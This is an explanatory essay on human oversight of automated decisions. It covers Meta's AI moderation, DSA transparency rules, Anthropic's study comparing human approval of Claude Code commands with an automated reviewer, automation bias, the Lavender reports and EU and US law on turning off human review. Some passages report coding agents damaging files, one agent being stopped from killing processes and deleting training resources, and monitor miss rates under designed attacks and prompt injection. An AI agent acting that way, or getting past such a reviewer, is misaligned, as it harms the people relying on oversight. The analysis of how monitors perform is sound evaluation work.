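### Meta's move to language models in 2026

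On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside companies and more on advanced AI for moderation. These companies include Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

By June, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* report that Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises. Meta planned for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. A classifier's threshold therefore matters less in deciding whether a person sees a post, because the reviewer for posts in the uncertain middle range is usually a model.

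Meta (2026) gives several reasons for the change. AI can respond faster to events and to scammers who keep changing their tactics, and it works in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages. AI can also take over repetitive reviews of graphic content. This matters because reviewers may otherwise spend whole working days looking at violence and abuse. The Oversight Board accepts this argument in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, and also accepts that human review alone can't cope with the volume of content.

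Money is probably another reason. The *Financial Times* reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says that its language models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Some of Meta's staff think the company is moving too quickly.

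Meta's other test results are mostly about fraud and impersonation. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. In a third test, AI recognised an account takeover from three changes that would each look harmless to a reviewer: a login from a new place, a new password and an edited profile.

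Software has an obvious advantage in tasks like these because it can compare many signals at once. The results are less informative about satire or political speech. The Oversight Board warns that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and wants independent oversight of the transition. An average can also hide large differences. For example, a model that makes 13 percent fewer errors overall could still make more than people do in Arabic.

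Meta has promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system has consistently outperformed the company's existing methods in tests. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it says that people will still write the policies, evaluate the models and handle the decisions with the greatest impact. Its two examples of such decisions are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta doesn't mention appeals against the removal of a single post, which are far more common.

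### What Meta's error rate means

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That percentage is a share of everything people posted, not of what Meta removed. People produced hundreds of billions of items in that quarter. For every 100 billion items, a rate just under 0.1 percent would allow nearly 100 million wrongful removals.

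The invented platform could make a similar claim. If its users publish 50 million posts a day, the 6,750 additional wrongful removals are 0.0135 percent of those posts, so the platform could lower its threshold to 0.80 and still truthfully report an error rate far below 0.1 percent.

The same report mentions that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025, but it doesn't give the number of posts affected. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much harmful content remains on its platforms. This may well be more consistent than human labelling, but if the measuring model misses the same kinds of harmful content as the enforcement model, the published figures will omit that content.

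### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It doesn't require a person to review a post before a platform removes it, and it doesn't regulate thresholds directly.

The requirement for human involvement comes later, when a user complains about a decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, whether it removed their post or left up a post they had reported as illegal. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", so Meta could not lawfully handle an EU user's complaint the way it handled the Al-Shifa appeal.

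This protects only users who complain. If 10 percent of the 6,750 people in the example complain, 675 cases reach a process that involves a person and the other 6,075 do not. The wording also does not specify how much the person must do. A reviewer who spends ten seconds accepting a model's recommendation has arguably taken part in the decision, and EU data protection law raises a similar question about automated decisions in general.

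Other articles deal with disclosure. When a platform restricts a post, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether software was used to detect the post and whether it was used to make the decision. Article 15 requires regular reports on automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and pay for an independent audit every year.

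### What outsiders can learn

The European Commission publishes the statements of reasons in an online database, without users' personal data. Each entry records whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated, so anyone can calculate what share of a platform's reported restrictions involved no person.

A large change in a threshold should be visible there. Suppose half of the 15,000 lowest-scoring posts in the example break the rules and the reviewers make no mistakes. At the 0.95 threshold, software removes 40,000 posts a day and reviewers remove 45,750, so 47 percent of removals are fully automated. At 0.80, software removes 85,000 and reviewers remove 7,500, so the automated share rises to 92 percent.

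An outsider who saw that jump would know that people were making fewer of the decisions, but not why. A wave of obvious spam or a better classifier that scored more posts above 0.95 could also raise the share. The database doesn't contain the scores, the threshold or the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether the removals were right. It also has no entries for posts that the platform left alone.

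The platforms fill in the entries themselves, and not always carefully. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The "partly automated" category is also broad enough that it could cover a careful decision on a post that software had found or a quick click on a model's recommendation.

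The Act's other sources answer different questions, and each has gaps:

| What an outsider may want to know | Where to look | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether software alone restricted a post | Statement of reasons | The post's score and the threshold |
| How often the software is wrong | The platform's transparency report | The individual decisions behind the error rate |
| How many people moderate in a language | Transparency report of a very large platform | Cases per person and minutes per case |
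| Whether people take part in deciding complaints | Audit report | What the person did in a particular case |

In autumn 2023, X reported 2,294 moderators for the EU and TikTok reported 6,125. TikTok's higher figure doesn't establish that its moderators spent longer on each case or saw a larger share of the doubtful posts. Comparing platforms should become easier because the Commission has required them to collect their data in a common format since July 2025.

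Auditors can check more than the public can because they can ask for internal records and test a sample of complaints. Their reports, which first appeared in late 2024, give a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each obligation. But the platform chooses and pays its auditor, and may remove confidential information from the published version. A yearly audit could easily miss a threshold that a platform lowered for only three weeks during a crisis.

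Regulators have the strongest powers. The Commission can inspect a very large platform's premises and require it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. It could therefore demand the thresholds, which the public can't see. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society.

### Enforcement so far

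The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay 120 million euros. The case covered misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data, but not how X uses people and software in moderation.

Users can also go to court. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after X made his account harder to find. The court held that X had not explained the restriction properly. A user can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

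In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta that were more relevant to human review. It said that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their side or attach evidence when they appealed. Meta denied breaking the law. A person who reviews such an appeal has little information beyond the post that the software has already assessed. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that users should be able to add context that a reviewer may have missed, such as that a post was satire or condemned the violence it showed. The Board says that features Meta introduced at its urging already help millions of users do this.

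## If people approve almost everything, is their approval worth protecting?

Human approval is worth protecting if it stops enough bad actions, or stops some that nothing else would. People who have to approve a coding agent's commands one after another seem to stop very few. A company that made its promise of human approval hard to reverse could therefore make its customers less safe, because it would have to keep relying on tired people who approve almost everything, even after software became available that catches several times as many dangerous actions.

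This objection is harder to answer than a complaint about cost or delay, because it accepts that safety should come first.

### What 1,053 testers caught

The main evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced the new default for Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

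The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The reviewer caught 800 that testers approved, while testers caught only six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
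| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and the reviewer caught 137 of the same commands, and neither caught 110 others. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone, and raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also did worst on the commands that the reviewer missed, where their help mattered most. They blocked only 5 percent of those 116 commands, compared with about 15 percent of the ones that the reviewer caught. The missed commands probably looked less dangerous to both the testers and the reviewer.

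People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Still, a developer who answers 200 prompts in a session answers three-quarters of them after the fiftieth.

### How much the study proves

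The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because they weren't using their own code and a wrong click couldn't destroy anything they cared about. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The test may also have suited the automated reviewer, which compares each action with what the user asked for. A dangerous command inserted into a session probably has little to do with the user's request. An agent's own mistakes are harder to recognise because they usually arise from the task. The first version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of such mistakes in Anthropic's earlier test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a considerably higher miss rate in scenarios that deliberately left unclear how much the user had authorised.

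Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the reviewer blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. But the first version needlessly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so excessive caution probably doesn't explain the result.

Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a decision to defend. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed in August that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't make them behave safely. But he pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

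These limits make the exact figures doubtful, but they probably don't reverse the result. If developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41 percent of them.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence. Serious unintended harm was more common in flagged sessions with manual approval (6.3 percent) than in those in auto mode (2.4 percent), and the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. But the company doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions its safety systems flagged. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about six harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

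### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. When Claude presents a plan instead, they reject it 39 percent of the time, 13 times their rejection rate for single prompts.

The 39 percent suggests that people read plans and are willing to say no. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step, because people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design. The 1,053 testers saw only a command, so their results don't measure how well people check plans.

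One reason for the difference may be that a plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a prompt often shows only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do, so even a well-rested expert can't make an informed decision from it.

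### Careful developers also approve without looking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested whether only careless developers approve commands without reading them. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review.

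The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 67 percent among the rest. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully can still miss what an agent does while writing it, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers working on safety-critical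 systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People who read diffs may also be more careful in general.

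The survey relies on what developers say about themselves, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. But the researchers don't sell a coding agent, and their findings fit Anthropic's.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence that it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by asking people to make a judgement, showing them incorrect advice, and counting how often they abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes this method and notes mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

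Whether people object seems to depend on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. Most approval gates have the same problem, because approving takes one click while refusing means working out what is wrong and what to do instead.

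However, people don't always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier.

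In the easier rounds, across all trials where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, including those where the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the trials, so excessive distrust was the more common mistake.

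The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment can't prove it. The order of the steps may matter too, because everyone had to form an opinion before seeing the machine's output. A developer at an approval gate sees the agent's proposal first and may never form an independent opinion.

Experiments can also exaggerate the bias if the participants don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, which is a good reason not to apply the 13.6 percent figure to every profession. But real stakes don't guarantee attention, as Citigroup's dismissed alerts show.

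### When oversight makes a bad system look acceptable

An ineffective check may do more harm than no check if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes this argument about software that helps decide matters such as bail, welfare and child protection. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight, and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies expect. Most research suggests that people can't do it reliably.

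Green argues that these policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will have the final say. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may be a junior official who had little chance of noticing the error. In a university article in *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

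Green wants agencies to justify their use of algorithms, not to remove people and leave the decisions to algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain its choice in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which is sensible because the agency can run the tests. Lawmakers don't seem to have taken the advice. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy.

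### Short checks on targets in Gaza

The gravest allegations of token approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The report was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Sources cited in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) said that the system, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and that its list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point.

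In the Guardian's account, reprinted on Magzter as *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, one officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human". According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or why the machine had chosen someone, and normally checked only that the target was male.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 1,500 days. The sources also said the army knew Lavender was only about 90 percent accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would not have identified the men who were wrongly listed.

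The Israeli military disputes this account. In its statement in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also says officers assess the expected harm to civilians for each target.

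Outsiders can't settle the matter. Meyer could not verify the anonymous accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* treats the checks of under a minute as claims from investigative reporting. If the claims are accurate, RUSI thinks automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue are likely causes. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. A Washington Post report syndicated in the NZ Herald describes a fuller process for another system, the Gospel, in which an analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target list.

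The two sides may partly be describing different things: what the military's directives require, and what the officers say they did. A directive that requires an independent examination doesn't guarantee one if commanders also demand more targets than analysts have time to examine.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes an argument similar to Green's, that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Whether or not that is right about Gaza, a signature on file for each target would not show whether the signer had thought about it for 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

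### What a person can still add

The best reply to the objection is that organisations can ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. The payment company's clerks spend 20 hours a day reviewing 400 payments, at three minutes each. In the same time, they could spend half an hour on each of the 40 largest payments and leave the other 360 to an automated reviewer. They would then have time to telephone the supplier, which they can't do in three minutes.

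Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted agents to check when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Fewer interruptions don't automatically produce better decisions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. That gives people more time for each decision, but they benefit only if the agent stops at the steps that matter. Approving a plan isn't enough, because the agent may depart from it or run into malicious instructions while carrying it out. The individual steps still need to be checked, and the evidence suggests that software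 should usually do this.

Another reply is that a person can be held responsible. An official who must sign a decision and may have to defend it later has a reason to refuse a bad one, and the people affected have someone to question. A model can't lose its job or testify in court. But holding the official responsible is fair only if they have the time, information and authority to refuse. If a clerk must approve 400 payments before going home, the manager who set that workload is more responsible for a missed fraud than the clerk. If the clerk is blamed instead, the signature protects the company rather than its customers, as Green warns.

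If thousands of companies use the same automated reviewer, they all share its blind spots, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it everywhere until the vendor fixes it. A group of people is less likely to have the same blind spots. The reviewer may also share blind spots with the agent if both are models from the same company. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing Claude Code's reviewer with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. The rate should be lower in ordinary use because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, but real attackers also look for weaknesses.

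This supports having a second check, but it is a weak argument for having a person approve every command. Most people would also miss a command that gets past the automated reviewer, since the testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Vendors can also fix a weak reviewer for all their customers at once, but they can't fix people's tiredness that way. Automated reviewers have prevented serious damage too. Inside Anthropic, one stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 computing units and deleting resources that training jobs were using.

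People are more useful when they know something the reviewer doesn't. A clerk may have heard that a supplier closed last month, and a developer may know that a colleague still needs an old branch. An organisation can use this knowledge better by asking people about an action's purpose and consequences than by asking them to spot a dangerous command.

### What a promise should specify

A promise that "a person approves every large payment" guarantees only that someone will be present. To be worth making hard to reverse, it should also specify how much time the person has, what they see, how many payments they review and how many bad ones they catch.

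Time and workload are easy to state. Suppose the payment company promises at least five minutes per payment and no more than 60 payments per clerk a day. To handle its 400 daily payments, it then needs seven clerks, or it has to raise the threshold and disclose the change. The clerk should see what the payment will do as well as what the software proposes, including the invoice, the supplier's history and whether the bank account has changed. For the largest payments, the company could have the clerk write down a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, as the cadets did.

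The company can measure the catch rate by planting fake bad payments without telling the clerks which they are. If the clerks catch 85 of 100, the true rate is probably between 77 and 91 percent. The company should also publish how many good payments the clerks refused, because a clerk who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. It should repeat the tests, including late in a shift, because clerks who do well early on may do badly after their fiftieth payment.

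If the company also uses an automated reviewer, it should count the planted payments that only the clerks caught. If that number is close to zero, like the six in Anthropic's study, the company should change what it asks the clerks to do before it locks in the arrangement.

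## Does the law treat switching off human review as a change that needs permission?

A company rarely needs outside permission to switch off human review. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring it, because some changes to a high-risk system trigger a new assessment. But it is unclear whether turning off a review setting counts, and the company would normally carry out the assessment itself. EU data protection law is stricter because it restricts important decisions that software makes alone, regardless of why no person is involved. In the United States, the company's main risk is breaking a public promise, and regulators can act only after it has done so.

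### Building oversight in and assigning people to it

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

The provider has to make oversight possible. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires that people be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider can build safeguards into the product or specify ones for the deployer to put in place. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system with a human on the loop can comply. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm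 a match before the deployer acts on it. That requirement does not apply in policing and border control if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer may organise this work as it likes. A company could therefore buy a tool with a well-designed stop button and still break the law if it assigns nobody to use the button.

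Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Remote biometric identification systems are the only ones whose logs must identify the people who checked a result. A hiring tool's log might therefore show that the system rejected a candidate but not whether a recruiter looked at the application. Deployers also have no express duty to report turning review off.

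### When a change makes a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definition, which covers a change to a system already on the market or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

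According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider must share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing. The deployer needs the new assessment even if it never passes the modified system to anyone else.

However, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, providers of hiring tools and most other listed high-risk systems do their own assessments, without an outside body. A deployer that became a provider would have to do a lot of paperwork and register in an EU database, but it wouldn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

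A provider can also avoid a new assessment by covering both modes in the original one, because a later switch between them was then foreseen. Article 43 makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after release, whose changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. But they can't make an unsupervised mode lawful just by mentioning it, because they must still show that each mode they include meets the requirements.

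### A retailer turns off review

Suppose a retailer receives 5,000 job applications a month, and its hiring tool proposes rejecting 4,500 of them. A recruiter spends two minutes on each proposed rejection, or 150 hours a month, before the tool sends the email. The HR manager then opens the vendor's settings page and unticks "recruiter confirms rejections". From then on, the tool sends every rejection without a recruiter confirming it.

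There is a good argument that this is a substantial modification. The conformity assessment covers the requirement for human oversight, and the retailer has removed most of that oversight. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines describe oversight as a prerequisite for compliance, and CERRE lists changes to oversight arrangements among those that may affect compliance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, also sets a lower threshold than the Act's definition, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance.

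The tool's intended purpose may have changed too. The Act defines this purpose to include the conditions of use in the provider's instructions and sales material. If the vendor sold the tool as an aid to recruiters who make the final decision, letting it make that decision itself arguably changes its purpose.

The argument that switching off review is ordinary use relies on the wording of Article 14, which requires a system that people can oversee. The tool still meets that requirement because the checkbox and the stop button both work. Only the retailer's use of them has changed, which Article 26 covers. The vendor also supplied the checkbox, so it presumably foresaw that someone would untick it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, says that substantial modification isn't generally an option for off-the-shelf tools with a specific function.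 If unticking a box made a shop a new provider, thousands of shops would need technical documentation for software they didn't write.

CERRE considers a similar case, in which an HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. It leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, because the risks may shift even though nobody has touched the code or the training data. (The series that includes this analysis had support or input from companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which sell AI systems themselves.)

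The answer probably depends on the vendor's instructions. If they allow both settings and the vendor's assessment covered both, unticking the box is ordinary use. The retailer must still assign someone to oversee the tool, but that person could check only a sample of the rejections. If the instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, unticking the box breaches Article 26 and greatly strengthens the argument that the retailer has changed the tool's purpose. A vendor that wants to attract customers has a reason to write permissive instructions.

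If the vendor unticked the box for all its customers in an update, it would be changing its own product and couldn't describe the change as a customer's staffing decision. The vendor would probably need a new assessment unless the first one had covered the new default.

The European Commission may settle some of this in guidelines, though these don't bind the courts. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mentioned in May 2026 that separate guidelines on Article 25 were still in preparation. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission has already taken the related position that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The hiring tool was therefore high-risk when a recruiter checked every rejection, and it still is without that check.

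### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start from August 2026 because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

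The rules apply to systems already in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. Unticking a box to switch off human review is hard to describe as a design change, so a retailer that keeps an old tool might never come under these rules.

The Act's high-risk rules don't cover most of the systems in earlier sections. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves a weapon's firing mode to rules such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. ESMA says AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, though the list of such uses is subject to annual review. Content moderation, which comes under the Digital Services Act, isn't on the list either, and coding agents are covered only if someone uses them for a listed purpose.

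Trading firms are nevertheless closer to needing permission than the retailer is. ESMA says they must timestamp, approve and record every material change to a trading algorithm or system. The approval comes from inside the firm. ESMA's examples of changes that may call for new tests include changes to thresholds, alert triggers and the logic of a kill switch.

### Decisions that software makes alone

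The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a more immediate problem for the retailer, because it has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

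There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

None of these exceptions fits the retailer well. European regulators accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when a job attracts tens of thousands of applications, but this retailer's recruiters were coping with 5,000. Regulators also doubt that people applying for work can consent freely. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. That change would help the retailer.

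Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each decision, so it is better suited to changes in a threshold than the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, which applies to the system. If the retailer leaves the box ticked but shows recruiters only the 200 rejected candidates closest to the cut-off, the other 4,300 rejections are still solely automated.

Keeping a person in the process may not be enough either. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

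Without this ruling, the lender could have said an employee made the decision, while the agency could have said it only supplied a number. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring tool if recruiters nearly always follow its ranking. The Court didn't say how often people must follow the software for this reasoning to apply, and frequent agreement may also mean that the software is good.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

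Under the European regulators' guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud.

The GDPR sets no minimum time for a review. If the retailer's recruiters spent 20 seconds on each rejection instead of two minutes, their monthly review time would fall from 150 hours to 25. Human review would still be switched on, but a court might well conclude that the software was making the decisions.

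Britain relaxed its version of these rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law. The new provisions took effect in February 2026. Software can now make significant decisions alone on most legal grounds, though tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

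A British retailer could therefore untick the box if it gave rejected candidates a way to reach a person. That may be a reasonable trade-off when mistakes are easy to correct. But, like the Digital Services Act's complaint rules, this safeguard protects only people who complain.

### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. A company's own statements matter more there, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

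Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also show that the statement, omission or practice is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money.

The payment company from the first section would have trouble passing this test, because it kept promising that a person reviews large payments after raising its limit for review to 1,000,000 dollars. A reasonable customer would probably consider a 900,000-dollar payment large, and may have chosen the company because of the check. If the company had published a limit, its promise would have been even harder to defend, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that never promised human review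 could usually drop it without deceiving anyone.

Because intent doesn't matter, a company could also be liable for repeating a vendor's mistaken description of a setting in good faith.

The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-call company, shows that a false technical claim can last for years. In November 2020, the FTC alleged that Zoom had claimed since at least 2016 to offer end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from seeing the content of meetings, when its protection was weaker. Ordinary users had no practical way to check. Zoom settled without paying a fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but its orders often last 20 years, and it can seek penalties if the company violates them.

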